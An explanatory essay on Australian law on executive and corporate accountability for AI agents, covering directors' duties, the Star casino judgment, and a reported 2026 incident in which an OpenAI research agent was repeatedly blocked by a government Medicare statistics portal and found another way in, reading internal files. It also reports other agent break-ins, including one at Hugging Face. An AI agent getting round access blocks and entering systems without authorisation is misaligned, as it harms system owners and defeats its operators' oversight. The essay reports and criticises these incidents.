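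A new rule due to take effect in December 2026 will require companies to disclose in their privacy policies that they use computer programs to make certain decisions with personal information. It covers decisions that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect somebody's rights or interests, such as a refusal of credit. A company can break this rule without fault. Because the rule is about disclosure, compliance doesn't depend on whether an agent's decisions are correct or terrible.

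### Should a company owe less care because it replaced a person?

Companies have the best chance of escaping liability for an AI agent under rules that depend on intention or knowledge. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) describes AI systems as agents that create risks for other people but have no intentions in the human sense. If liability requires an intention, a company could avoid it by giving the work to software. The paper, by two Yale law professors, proposes a way to prevent this. It is about American law, but the problem is the same in Australia.

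They propose using objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the defendant was thinking. Where a rule requires intention, courts should presume that an AI system intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies that design, maintain and use the system should have to take reasonable care, or meet a higher standard where the law already sets one for humans. A company should not get "a reduced duty of care" by replacing a person with software. For example, an investment firm that must put its clients' interests first would owe them the same loyalty after an AI agent took over the accounts.

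The most serious objection to objective standards is that they can penalise people who meant no harm and discourage useful activity. American courts sometimes require proof of a guilty state of mind for this reason. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person accused of making threats online understood their threatening nature. Otherwise, people might avoid lawful speech for fear that it would be treated as a threat. Companies might similarly decide not to deploy a useful agent because they could be liable for something nobody intended.

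Ayres and Balkin reply that such protections exist for the sake of human liberty, and that today's AI systems have no liberty to protect and are not deterred from speaking by the threat of a lawsuit. That is true of the software, but the people who deploy it can be deterred, so the reply does not fully answer the objection. The better answer is that a duty of reasonable care requires only reasonable precautions, and businesses already owe that duty when they use staff or machinery. An individual who uses an agent to publish political opinions has a stronger case for special protection than a bank that uses one to process loans.

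Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, dispute that AI agents should always count as lacking intentions. They point to experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. Their practical disagreement with Ayres and Balkin is smaller than it sounds, because Ayres and Balkin would also have courts ascribe intentions to AI systems where necessary, and Gervais and Nay do not want to make AI systems legal persons.

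Ayres and Balkin don't settle what an equal duty means. In the lift example, it might mean that the shopping centre must take as much care in choosing and supervising the agent as it took with the coordinator. A careful centre would then still escape liability for the agent's mistake, though not for the coordinator's. To put the shopper in the same position in both cases, a court would have to judge the agent's reading of the log as if a person had done it, and hold the centre liable if a reasonable coordinator would have noticed the fault. That would in effect be vicarious liability, and after *Bird*, such a change would probably have to come from parliament.

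## When can executives and directors be held personally liable?

A company that has to pay for its AI agent's mistake usually cannot recover the money from its chief executive. The company is a separate legal person, so its executives and directors are liable only if a rule applies to their own conduct. The main rule is the duty of care and diligence in section 180(1) of the Corporations Act. It only partly supports Bayer Rosmarin's claim, because a chief executive who lets an agent do harm can be liable under it only if they were careless.

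People who are knowingly involved in a company's breach of consumer law can also be liable for it. Mallesons' *Oversight* (2026), a digest of cases against directors, reports substantial penalties for directors over workplace safety failures.

### What the duty requires

Section 180(1) applies to officers, meaning directors and the senior managers who take part in decisions affecting the whole business or a substantial part of it. They must be as careful and diligent as a reasonable person with the same office and responsibilities would be at a company in the same circumstances. Lander & Rogers' *Cassimatis v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* explains that the standard is objective. A court compares what the officer did with what a reasonable officer would have done, so trying hard is not enough.

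A company's circumstances include its size, its business and the risks that come with it. *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026), a lecture by the Chief Justice of New South Wales, quotes an appeal judge's view that a company's circumstances extend to "any breach or potential breach of law by the corporation". For a company that uses AI agents, they would presumably include how many customers the agents deal with, what the agents can do without approval and what has already gone wrong. A retailer whose agent recommends paint colours needs less from its directors than a bank whose agent decides which borrowers get more time to pay.

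Officers owe this duty to the company, so a customer whom an AI agent has treated badly generally can't use section 180(1) to sue a director. The company can claim compensation for its own loss, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, can ask a court to penalise the officer or ban them from managing companies. The court can impose a penalty only if the breach was serious or materially harmed the company's interests or its ability to pay its creditors.

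A company's breach of the law does not by itself put its officers in breach. According to Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*, the duty covers only dangers that an officer could reasonably have foreseen, and an officer need not act on a danger if the expected benefits outweigh it. The law firm Ashurst points out that anyone can foresee that a company will suffer if it breaks the law, but it is harder for ASIC to prove that a particular business decision carried a foreseeable risk of that harm. If an AI agent misleads customers, ASIC would have to show that a reasonable person in the director's job would have seen the danger in launching that agent with those safeguards.

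### How a company's breach can lead to a personal one

The leading example is the collapse of Storm Financial, an investment advice company that Emmanuel and Julie Cassimatis owned and ran. The Federal Court of Australia's *Cassimatis v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2020) describes the "Storm model", in which clients borrowed against their homes, took out a further loan secured against their investments, and used the money to invest in funds that tracked the share market and to pay Storm's fees.

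Paul and Valerie Dodson were 60 and 55 when Storm advised them to do this. They had sold their cake shop, owned their home and had about A$300,000 in superannuation and a managed fund. After the 2008 financial crisis they owed A$287,000 on a home loan and had A$197,000 to put towards it, and neither could afford to retire.

The trial judge found that Storm had broken the law by giving unsuitable advice to the Dodsons and nine other investors, all of whom were over 50 and had little prospect of recovering from a large loss. The case against Storm's two directors depended on further findings about their own conduct. The judge found that they had an "extraordinary" degree of control over Storm, required it to use the model and should have known that advisers were applying it to vulnerable people. A reasonable director would have taken precautions. Their failure to do so exposed Storm to foreseeable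 harm, because discovery of the breaches would threaten its licence and its existence.

The couple were Storm's only shareholders, and the company was solvent at the time. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Cassimatis (No 8)* (Edelman, 2016), the trial judge found that people in that position could breach a duty to their own company, and that the couple had done so. They lost their appeal by two judges to one.

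Lawyers call this route to personal liability "stepping stones", as Bednall does in *Storm Financial*. The name is slightly misleading, because to get from the first stone to the second, ASIC still has to prove that the officer was careless.

The case could matter for AI agents because the Storm model worked like a standing instruction, which advisers applied to people it didn't suit. An executive who insists on using an agent that treats all customers alike, despite knowing that some are vulnerable, would be in a similar position. But few executives of large companies have as much control as the Cassimatises had. A chief executive who approved a budget for "AI in customer service" and left the design to others would be much less directly involved in any harm.

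### The Star casino case

A more recent case shows how the duty applies inside a large company, the listed casino operator Star Entertainment Group. Star got much of its business from junkets, which bring high-spending gamblers to casinos. The largest was Suncity, whose turnover at Star reached about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). Star gave Suncity an exclusive gaming room, Salon 95, and kept dealing with the junket despite reports that it had criminal links.

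Star also let customers use China UnionPay debit cards to get money for gambling, which the card company prohibited. Customers obtained more than A$900 million with the cards from National Australia Bank machines between 2013 and 2019. When the bank asked whether customers were using the cards to gamble, Star misled it.

ASIC sued four executives and seven non-executive directors in December 2022. Two executives later admitted breaches. In March 2026, after a trial of the others, Justice Michael Lee found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former general counsel, Paula Martin, had breached section 180(1).

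Bekier's failures began in 2018. Lee (2026) recounts in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* that Bekier had read an email with alarming information about Suncity, and a report by the accounting firm KPMG that exposed gaps in Star's checks for money laundering. Star did not ask where junket operators got their money. Bekier did not make sure the board knew about the email, or recommend that Star suspend its dealings with Suncity until it had made proper checks.

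He again failed to act in 2019, after the media had reported allegations about Suncity and a rival casino company, Crown. When a newspaper asked why Star still worked with Suncity, he answered, "Why not?" In March 2020 he received a letter stating that the transactions on the cards had nothing to do with gambling. He accepted at trial that he knew this was false, but he had not asked to see what Star had told the bank.

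Martin had also kept information about Suncity from the board in 2018 and 2019. In November 2019 she approved an email to the bank that she knew was false, telling a colleague that the draft "looks ok". She claimed not to have realised it was misleading, but Lee thought this "defied credulity" from an experienced solicitor. She was also company secretary and later became chief legal and risk officer. The Crown Solicitor's Office notes that the court would not divide her duties between these jobs, so she was responsible for dealing with a risk regardless of the role in which she had learned of it.

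ASIC did not prove everything it alleged. It acknowledges that the court cleared Bekier over approving more credit for two junket customers. Lee also rejected the argument that Martin should have ended or suspended the relationship with Suncity herself; her duty was to tell the board what she knew.

Lee dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors, and ASIC decided not to appeal. Directors can rely on what managers tell them without checking it, unless they know, or with ordinary care should know, of a reason to doubt it. Star's managers had understated the problems in their reports, according to the Institute of Directors NZ's *Directors duties and escalating risk*, and the directors did not know enough to be in breach.

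The directors won, but Justice Lee wrote that the evidence did not generally show vigilant directors with enquiring minds, and that their success was not an endorsement of how the board had worked. He attributed the result partly to how ASIC had framed its case, so directors of other companies can't assume that passivity is safe.

In June 2026 he ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. Martin must pay A$400,000 and received a seven-year ban, which she had not opposed. They must also pay 45% of ASIC's costs. Each faced penalties of up to A$2.3 million, mostly for conduct after Parliament raised the maximum in March 2019.

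Lee said he would have imposed larger penalties if ASIC had not already made a "generous" deal with the two executives who admitted breaches. Gregory Hawkins, the chief casino officer, had paid A$180,000 and received an 18-month ban, and Harry Theodore, the finance chief, had paid A$60,000 and received a nine-month ban. According to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026), Bekier and Martin both appealed on 14 July 2026, so a higher court could still change the findings or penalties.

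### Accepting accountability does not settle liability

Bekier had already done much of what Bayer Rosmarin's rule requires of a chief executive. During a public inquiry into Star in March 2022, he said he was ultimately accountable for its processes, people and culture, and resigned. Lee gave him some credit for this when deciding the penalty, but it did not protect him from liability. Lee called "I accept responsibility" a "familiar formula in public life" and said it proved little unless the person explained what they had done wrong and what they should have done instead.

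The lawsuit may also have hurt Bekier's career more than his resignation alone would have. He told the court that recruiters had said it had effectively ended his chances of another senior job. Bayer Rosmarin resigned from Optus but was never sued by a regulator, and two years later she was running another large company.

Bayer Rosmarin said that the "executive team and board" are accountable, but the Star judgment also found four executives liable and cleared seven non-executive directors who held office during the same scandal. The result depended on what each person knew and what their job required, and the Institute of Directors NZ points out that it does not draw a fixed line between two kinds of director. Her claim works as a statement about who must answer for a company. However, a director who used it to judge their own legal risk would overestimate the chance of being held liable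 for problems they didn't know about, and might underestimate that chance once someone had told them.

If directors are safer when they don't know about a problem, they may prefer not to hear about it. The law limits this by requiring them to put themselves in a position to guide and monitor management. They also cannot excuse themselves by saying they received too much information to cope with, according to the court's summary of the case, reproduced in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)* (2026). A warning may therefore count against a director if it was in a board paper they didn't read, but probably not if it never left the chief executive's inbox.

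### Can a director rely on AI?

The Corporations Act lets directors delegate work and rely on other people, within limits. In a May 2026 lecture, Bell considered how these rules apply to AI. He focused mainly on directors who use AI in their own work, for example to summarise board papers or evaluate an acquisition. He distinguished this from a company's use of AI in its operations, such as an agent that deals with customers.

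Bell describes an American case that shows the dangers of executives using AI themselves. After Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher, bought a game studio, its chief executive wanted to escape an agreement that could cost the company US$250 million. Krafton's lawyers warned him of the risks, so he turned to ChatGPT and followed almost all its recommendations. A Delaware court found that this breached the agreement, and his exchanges with ChatGPT became evidence against him.

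Section 198D of the Corporations Act allows directors to delegate their powers to a committee, another director, an employee or "any other person". An AI system is not a person, and Bell concluded that there is "no power to delegate to AI". Under section 190, directors are responsible for what their delegate does unless they reasonably believed that the delegate was reliable, competent and likely to comply with directors' duties. Directors who handed a function directly to an AI system could not use that exception. Bell left open what would happen if directors delegated to an employee who then had AI do the work.

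Under section 189, a court will presume that a director acted reasonably in relying on information or advice from a competent employee, an expert or a fellow director, provided the director acted in good faith and assessed it independently. Bell doubted that an AI system's output would qualify on its own. He also asked how a director could independently assess advice when nobody can examine the data and reasoning behind it.

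Under the business judgment rule in section 180(2), an officer meets the duty of care if they made a decision in good faith, had no material personal interest in it, were suitably informed, and rationally believed it was best for the company. The officer must have reasoned about the decision, but the reasoning does not have to be convincing. Bell thought it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopted an AI system's recommendation could use this defence. Some scholars argue that directors may eventually need to consult AI to be properly informed. Bell accepted that this might be true of some decisions, but he thought it too prescriptive to require boards to search everything available online.

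Only some of this applies to agents in a company's operations. Section 198D is about directors' powers, so it does not prevent a shop from letting an agent issue refunds, a job that directors never did. But the limits on reliance still matter when directors oversee the agent. If an employee checks a sample of its decisions and reports to the board each month, the directors can probably rely on the report. If the agent writes the report and no human checks it, section 189 probably does not protect them.

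The business judgment rule applies more fully to decisions about AI agents. A board would have a good defence if it had compared an agent's likely benefits with its test results and risks, even if the agent later did serious harm. Bell cites earlier judgments that the rule protects only conscious decisions, so it would not protect a board that never thought about safeguards. The rule also covers officers who are not directors, whereas sections 189 and 190 protect only directors.

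Bell suggested that directors' duty of care will increasingly require them to know how their company uses AI. He said it might even be argued that directors can no longer simply defer to management on the company's use of AI to help make decisions. He was speaking in a lecture, so his remarks are not binding, but lawyers are likely to use a chief justice's argument in court.

### The stricter rules for financial companies

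Banks, insurers and the trustees of superannuation funds are also subject to the Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023. ASIC administers the Act with the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the financial soundness of these institutions. The regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and superannuation trustees since March 2025.

Each institution must register its "accountable persons", who are its directors and the senior executives who run the business or important parts of it, such as technology or risk. Accountable persons must act with honesty, integrity, skill and care, and deal openly with the regulators. They must also take reasonable steps to prevent damage to the institution's financial standing and material breaches of certain financial laws.

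Reasonable steps include having proper controls, guarding against inappropriate delegation, having ways to find and fix problems, and acting on suspected breaches. For an executive in charge of an agent that assesses loan applications, they might mean testing it on old applications, limiting what it can approve, giving staff a way to report strange decisions, and switching it off when the reports come in.

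The regulators can disqualify people who breach these duties from serving as accountable persons. Institutions must also hold back at least 40% of an accountable person's bonus for at least four years in most cases, and reduce the bonus if the person breaches the duties. Individuals do not face fines under the Act simply for breaching these duties.

This is the closest Australian law comes to Bayer Rosmarin's rule, because it identifies in advance who must answer for each part of a business. It is weaker than her rule, since an accountable person who took reasonable steps has complied even if the agent did harm. It also doesn't apply to telecommunications companies, so it would not have covered her at Optus.

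The regime covers the private health insurance business of Bayer Rosmarin's current company, Australian Unity, but not its aged care services, unless their problems affect the insurer. She would herself be an accountable person if her position gives her senior executive responsibility for managing or controlling the insurer, as a group chief executive's position often does. Her bonus could then be at risk under this law if an agent wrongly refused health insurance claims, but probably not if an agent made mistakes in a retirement village.

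### What the regulators have said about AI

The federal government has no current plan to rewrite directors' duties for AI. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies largely on existing laws that apply to any technology, so what ASIC and APRA say about those laws matters more.

In October 2024 ASIC reported a gap between companies' use of AI and the policies meant to govern it. In a passage Bell quotes, it told directors and officers that their duties extend to "the adoption, deployment and use of AI". That wording covers agents in a company's operations as well as a director's own use of a chatbot. In its plan for 2025–26, ASIC signalled enforcement action over "poor use of AI".

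Joe Longo, then ASIC's chair, told directors in March 2026 that every board needed to discuss AI and decide how much risk, and what kinds, it would accept. In April, APRA wrote to the financial industry that "governance maturity is lagging" behind the adoption of AI, and that many boards still lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management about it. In May, ASIC warned companies that new AI models were making cyberattacks easier and told them not to wait for "perfect clarity" before strengthening their defences.

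These statements create no new duties, but they could affect what a court considers foreseeable. A director in 2022 could plausibly have said that nobody expected a customer service agent to cause a legal problem. After several warnings from the two main regulators, a bank director would struggle to say the same. However, a general warning about AI is not evidence that a particular agent is faulty.

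### Three people and one faulty agent

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to decide hardship requests, in which borrowers who have lost income ask for more time or lower repayments. Staff used to reject 20% of these requests. The agent wrongly counts earnings from casual work as zero, predicts that casual workers will never catch up on their repayments, and rejects 65%. In three months it wrongly turns away 1,400 borrowers. Some sell their cars to keep up with repayments, and others default. Assume the bank has broken credit law.

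In the fourth week, the head of the hardship team emails the chief executive the rejection figures and three examples of obvious mistakes. In the seventh week, a group of financial counsellors sends 40 more examples. The chief executive doesn't reply to either and tells the board that the launch has gone well.

The chief executive is probably liable under section 180(1). The warnings were specific, the harm to the bank was foreseeable, and pausing the agent while somebody read the 43 files would have been a small burden. As at Star, the chief executive had the information and did not pass it on. The business judgment rule is unlikely to help, because ignoring an email is not a decision about what is best for the bank. The chief executive has probably also failed to take the reasonable steps required by the Financial Accountability Regime, and could lose part of a bonus and be disqualified.

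The chief executive would be in a much better legal position if they had ordered a review after the first email and a competent reviewer had mistakenly cleared the agent. A court might well find that the chief executive had taken reasonable care, even though the borrowers would have suffered just as much and the chief executive would still be accountable under Bayer Rosmarin's rule.

The technology chief had planned to test the agent on 2,000 old requests, which would have revealed the error, but skipped the test to launch before the end of the quarter. Section 180(1) applies only if the technology chief is an officer, which depends on how much influence the job has over the bank as a whole. If it does apply, the question is whether a reasonable technology chief would have let untested software decide which people in financial trouble got help.

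A good answer might be that 3,000 borrowers were waiting for a decision on their loans and the same agent had performed well at another bank with similar customers. A technology chief who had weighed those facts against the risk might succeed with the business judgment defence, even if the decision to launch was poor. The defence would be weaker if the chief's bonus had depended on the launch date, since a court might treat that as a material personal interest. It would fail if the chief had never considered whether the test mattered.

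The non-executive director received two board papers about the agent. Both said it had cut the average wait for a decision from 12 days to one, and neither mentioned rejections. After the Star case, she is probably not liable. Holding Redlich describes the test as whether the information before her was enough to awaken her suspicion. The papers probably weren't, because a bank would hope for faster decisions from such an agent. As a director, she is also an accountable person under the Financial Accountability Regime, but her duty there is to take reasonable steps within her own responsibilities.

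Her position would change if the second paper had included the rejection rate, even in a table on page 212. She would then have had the rate, which had more than tripled, and saying that the paper was too long to read would not help her.

ASIC could also argue that she should have asked how the bank was checking the agent's decisions, whatever the papers said. That case would be harder to win, because the court in *Bekier* refused to judge officers by what they would have done with information they never had. ASIC would have to show that a reasonable director of that bank would have asked the question, probably starting with APRA's letter.

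## Who answers when an AI developer's own agent does harm?

The bank in that example might have been able to blame another company, the developer of its agent. When one of OpenAI's own agents broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, OpenAI had no other company to blame, because it had both built the agent and deployed it. If Bayer Rosmarin is right, OpenAI's executives and board have to answer for what the agent did.

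### The break-in

Services Australia, a government agency, runs a website where researchers can look up statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) in New York, Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's research team had been using an internal model as an agent to research public spending on medicines. He said the website repeatedly blocked the agent, which "didn't accept no for an answer" and found another way in.

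The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access. Albanese said there was no evidence that the break-in had affected any individual or spread to the rest of the agency's network. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the incident "relatively minor", but both men called it unacceptable.

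Bayer Rosmarin's phrase "in its name" seems to cover this agent even though nobody at OpenAI wanted it to break in, because it did so to get the spending figures OpenAI had asked for. An employee who did the same would have been doing the company's work in a way the company had not approved, and the chief executive would still have to explain it.

### The delay

Most of the dates below come from government emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, tabled in parliament at a senator's request. The dates are in Australian time.

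| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 am |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and alerts the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
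| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the break-in, nine days after the email |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it |
| 29 September (28 September in the US) | OpenAI apologises |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive appears before a parliamentary inquiry |
| 23 November | Gallagher tables almost 100 pages of messages |

Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 84 days between the break-in and OpenAI's email. For the first 54, by OpenAI's account, nobody at the company knew what the agent had done, so the obvious criticism is that OpenAI was not watching closely enough. The agent's conduct may have surprised everyone, but people at OpenAI knew about it for the other 30 days and decided to wait before telling Australia.

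Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. That was a poor reason not to warn the agency, even if it would have justified not announcing who was at fault. The agency could have started checking and repairing its server while OpenAI investigated. The weakness was still there in September, and anyone else could have found it.

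The choice of inbox was also careless. Stone points out that OpenAI had about 75 staff in Australia, according to a commercial directory, and had hired a lobbying firm in July. Its representatives had previously arranged announcements with ministers' offices. Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, before the company notified the government, though Marles said he did not know what Altman knew at the time. What Altman knew partly determines whether he is to blame for the silence, but under Bayer Rosmarin's rule he is accountable either way.

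By Bayer Rosmarin's reasoning about systems that don't work, the people who run Services Australia also have to answer for the portal's weakness, though that does not excuse OpenAI for entering it. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email, and he described the method as "not super-sophisticated".

### What OpenAI's executives said

Altman discussed the incident with Albanese on the day of the announcement, but Kwon flew to Sydney for the hearing. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, noted that Altman's absence spared the company full public scrutiny. Bayer Rosmarin had faced the Senate herself in 2023, but her rule doesn't specify which executive should appear.

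Kwon accepted that OpenAI's response "was not good enough", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He said the company had learned that it should tell the people affected early, even with partial information, and use all the right channels. He also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sensible, since criminals could use agents in the same way, but other organisations would have to pay to guard against a danger that OpenAI had just demonstrated.

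It is unclear who will pay for the damage already done. Stone asked how much staff time the government's response had taken and what other work it had delayed, and nobody could tell him. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI will support government work with credits from a $1 billion fund for protecting essential services. The credits may be useful, but they do not reimburse the government for its costs. Optus likewise offered its customers extra data after the 2023 outage.

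OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching for other incidents, with AI models reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. It told the inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the company's first public list of Australian agencies. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites. Ten days later it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI classed two of them as "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them. The delays suggest that OpenAI's monitoring had been poor in more than one case, but they don't prove that Kwon's promise was empty,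 because a company can't report an incident it has not yet found.

In its written apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI said that one way it intended "to take accountability" was to help Australia develop ways to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. Promising future cooperation is only part of accountability. OpenAI has explained a good deal, but no executive is publicly known to have lost a job or any pay over the break-in. Kwon said the company should have notified people sooner, which goes further than the bare "I accept responsibility" that Justice Lee criticised in the Star case. In his reported evidence, Kwon did not say who had decided to wait.

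Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, wrote that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) recounts that when Walsh appeared before the committee two weeks later, its deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied the questions beforehand. Duniam had a point, but preparing for a hearing is the committee's job. Executives who have a duty to answer can still leave out the important things if nobody presses them.

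### Could OpenAI or its officers be prosecuted?

In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Walsh said Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and that OpenAI's officers "need to be held accountable". He called the company's cybersecurity "woeful" and argued that it could easily have prevented the break-in, if necessary by disconnecting the computer from the internet. But that would have made the research task impossible, since the task was to find information online. His better argument is that a company that gives agents internet access should supervise what they do there.

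Blaine Hattie, a lawyer at Sutton Laurence King, could not say whether anybody had committed an offence, but he gave unauthorised access to restricted data as an example of a relevant offence. He called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". Software cannot have the intention or knowledge that the offence requires, so a prosecutor would have to prove that a person or company had it. Hattie thought that would be very difficult when the agent did something its operator had neither directed nor foreseen.

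Walsh and Hattie may both be right. Walsh mainly says that people at OpenAI were careless and deserve blame, and Hattie says that carelessness is not enough for a conviction.

The offence is in the Commonwealth Criminal Code and carries up to two years in prison. The prosecutor must show that the accused caused the access, intended to cause it and knew that it was unauthorised. Causation may be the easiest to prove, because the Code treats people as causing access if their conduct substantially contributed to it, and somebody at OpenAI started the agent. Intent and knowledge are much harder to prove. Somebody who asks an agent for figures on medicine spending intends to get the figures, not to break into a server.

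The Code treats a company as having done what its employees, agents and officers did within the scope of their work or authority. As in civil law, "agents" here does not include software. The prosecutor must also show that the company itself had the necessary intention or knowledge, by proving that it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. There are four main ways to prove this.

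- The board intentionally, knowingly or recklessly carried out the conduct, or authorised or permitted the offence.
- A senior manager whose conduct can fairly be taken to represent the company's policy did so. The company has a defence if it proves that it exercised due diligence to prevent this.
- The company had a corporate culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach.
- The company failed to create and maintain a corporate culture that required people to obey the law in question.

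"Corporate culture" means an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company as a whole or in the part of it where the offence took place. Suppose a haulage firm's written policy forbids drivers to falsify their rest records, but its managers set delivery times that nobody could meet legally and praise the drivers who meet them. A court could judge the firm's culture by that practice rather than by the written policy.

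There is some evidence for a similar argument about OpenAI. Stone cites a New York Times report that the company ignored employees who had warned, months before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, that it was not monitoring its tests properly. If managers knew that agents sometimes broke into other people's systems and let the tests continue, a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI tolerated the break-ins. Dana McKay, an associate dean at RMIT University, argued that it was "a bit disingenuous" to call the agent's behaviour misaligned, because the models "are programmed to overcome obstacles". Her point would help to show that the danger was foreseeable.

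But a company can be warned about poor monitoring without knowing that an agent would enter a government server without permission. A more basic legal problem is that the culture rules were designed for companies whose people break the law, and they refer to permitting "the commission of the offence". If no human at OpenAI intended the access, the company could argue that there was no offence for its culture to permit. A prosecutor could reply that the rules exist so that a company can be guilty when no individual manager is. Courts have had few chances to interpret the rules, and either side might win.

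The Code's rule on negligence would fit the facts better, but it does not apply because unauthorised access is not an offence of negligence. Under that rule, a court can consider the conduct of a company's people as a whole, even if no single person was negligent. It can take into account inadequate supervision or a failure to get important information to the right people.

A conviction would do little to punish OpenAI, and the publicity would matter more than the fine. The usual formula for converting a prison term into a company's fine gave a maximum of about A$200,000 for one offence in June 2026, less than half what OpenAI says it spends in a day reviewing its agents' past behaviour.

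The company's guilt would not pass to its officers either. A prosecutor would have to prove that Altman or another executive personally committed the offence or intentionally helped someone else commit it, and there is no public evidence of that. The duty of care in section 180(1) of the Corporations Act would also be hard to use against them. It can apply to officers of a foreign company, but only for conduct connected with the company's business or acts in Australia. ASIC would have to show that the officers were careless towards OpenAI's interests, not those of the hacked server's owner.

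### What the government has done

Albanese set up a taskforce on the day he announced the break-in. His department leads it, and its members include the Australian AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency. Services Australia knows the portal best, but the taskforce is also examining how well the government handles such incidents, so Services Australia is helping to review its own conduct.

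The government said it would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. At the end of September it intended to pursue criminal charges if it could, but it had not worked out who was legally responsible. It was still considering the question when Kwon gave evidence a week later. No charge is publicly known to have followed. Albanese had at first complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to report the break-in, but by then he was calling the company "constructive and open".

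New legislation may have a greater effect. The government plans to introduce AI safety laws in 2027 and is considering a duty to report security incidents that involve AI. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome such a duty. Stone argues that the law must require disclosure because AI companies hold almost all the evidence about what their agents did, and the owner of a damaged system may have no other way to find out.

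A reporting duty would avoid much of the difficulty Hattie describes. The prosecutor or regulator would not need to show that anybody wanted the agent to break in, only that the company knew about the break-in and did not report it in time. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline would have cut the 30 days of silence to three. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed, unless the law also required developers to monitor their agents or set the deadline from when a careful company would have found out. Without one of those rules, a company could reduce what it had to report by monitoring its agents less closely.

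Parliament will also have to decide who bears the duty. If only the company does, the likely result is a fine for the company, as with Optus. Parliament could instead follow the model of the Financial Accountability Regime and require each company to name a senior executive responsible for detecting and reporting what its agents do.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, reported the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. As of early December, the state had not proved its allegations.

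The claim concerns what OpenAI should have foreseen and prevented, which is more promising than trying to prove that the company meant its agents to attack anyone. A Californian court's decision would not bind an Australian one, but the lawsuit could bring out internal documents that Australian investigators would want to read about what OpenAI's managers knew before July. The lawsuit could also matter to Bayer Rosmarin's argument if it revealed which executives had heard the employees' warnings and what they did next.

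### When a company buys its agent from a developer

Most companies that use AI agents buy them or build them on another company's model. The developer and the deployer are then different companies, and each can blame the other. A fault might come from the model, from the instructions and permissions the deployer gave it, or from a combination that neither company had tested.

The contract between an AI developer and its customer usually determines how they share the loss. Standard terms for AI services tend to favour the developer. They commonly warn that the output may be wrong and make the customer responsible for checking it. They also exclude some kinds of loss, such as lost profits, and cap the developer's total liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. A developer may also promise to cover the customer's losses from particular claims, which is called an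 indemnity, but these promises often cover little more than copyright. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap for serious failures such as data breaches.

Suppose a hotel group pays A$200,000 a year for an agent that manages bookings. Over a long weekend, a fault in the agent leads it to sell 6,000 room nights that the hotels don't have, and the group spends A$250 on each to put guests up elsewhere, or A$1.5 million in total. If the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, the group can recover at most A$200,000 and must bear the other A$1.3 million. If the error arose because the group's own staff had connected the agent to an old list of rooms, the group would probably recover nothing.

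Australian law places some limits on these terms. Courts can strike out unfair terms in standard contracts with small businesses, and companies that use such terms risk penalties. A developer that misled customers about what its agent could do would also have trouble relying on a disclaimer. A large hotel group that had read and signed the terms would have less protection.

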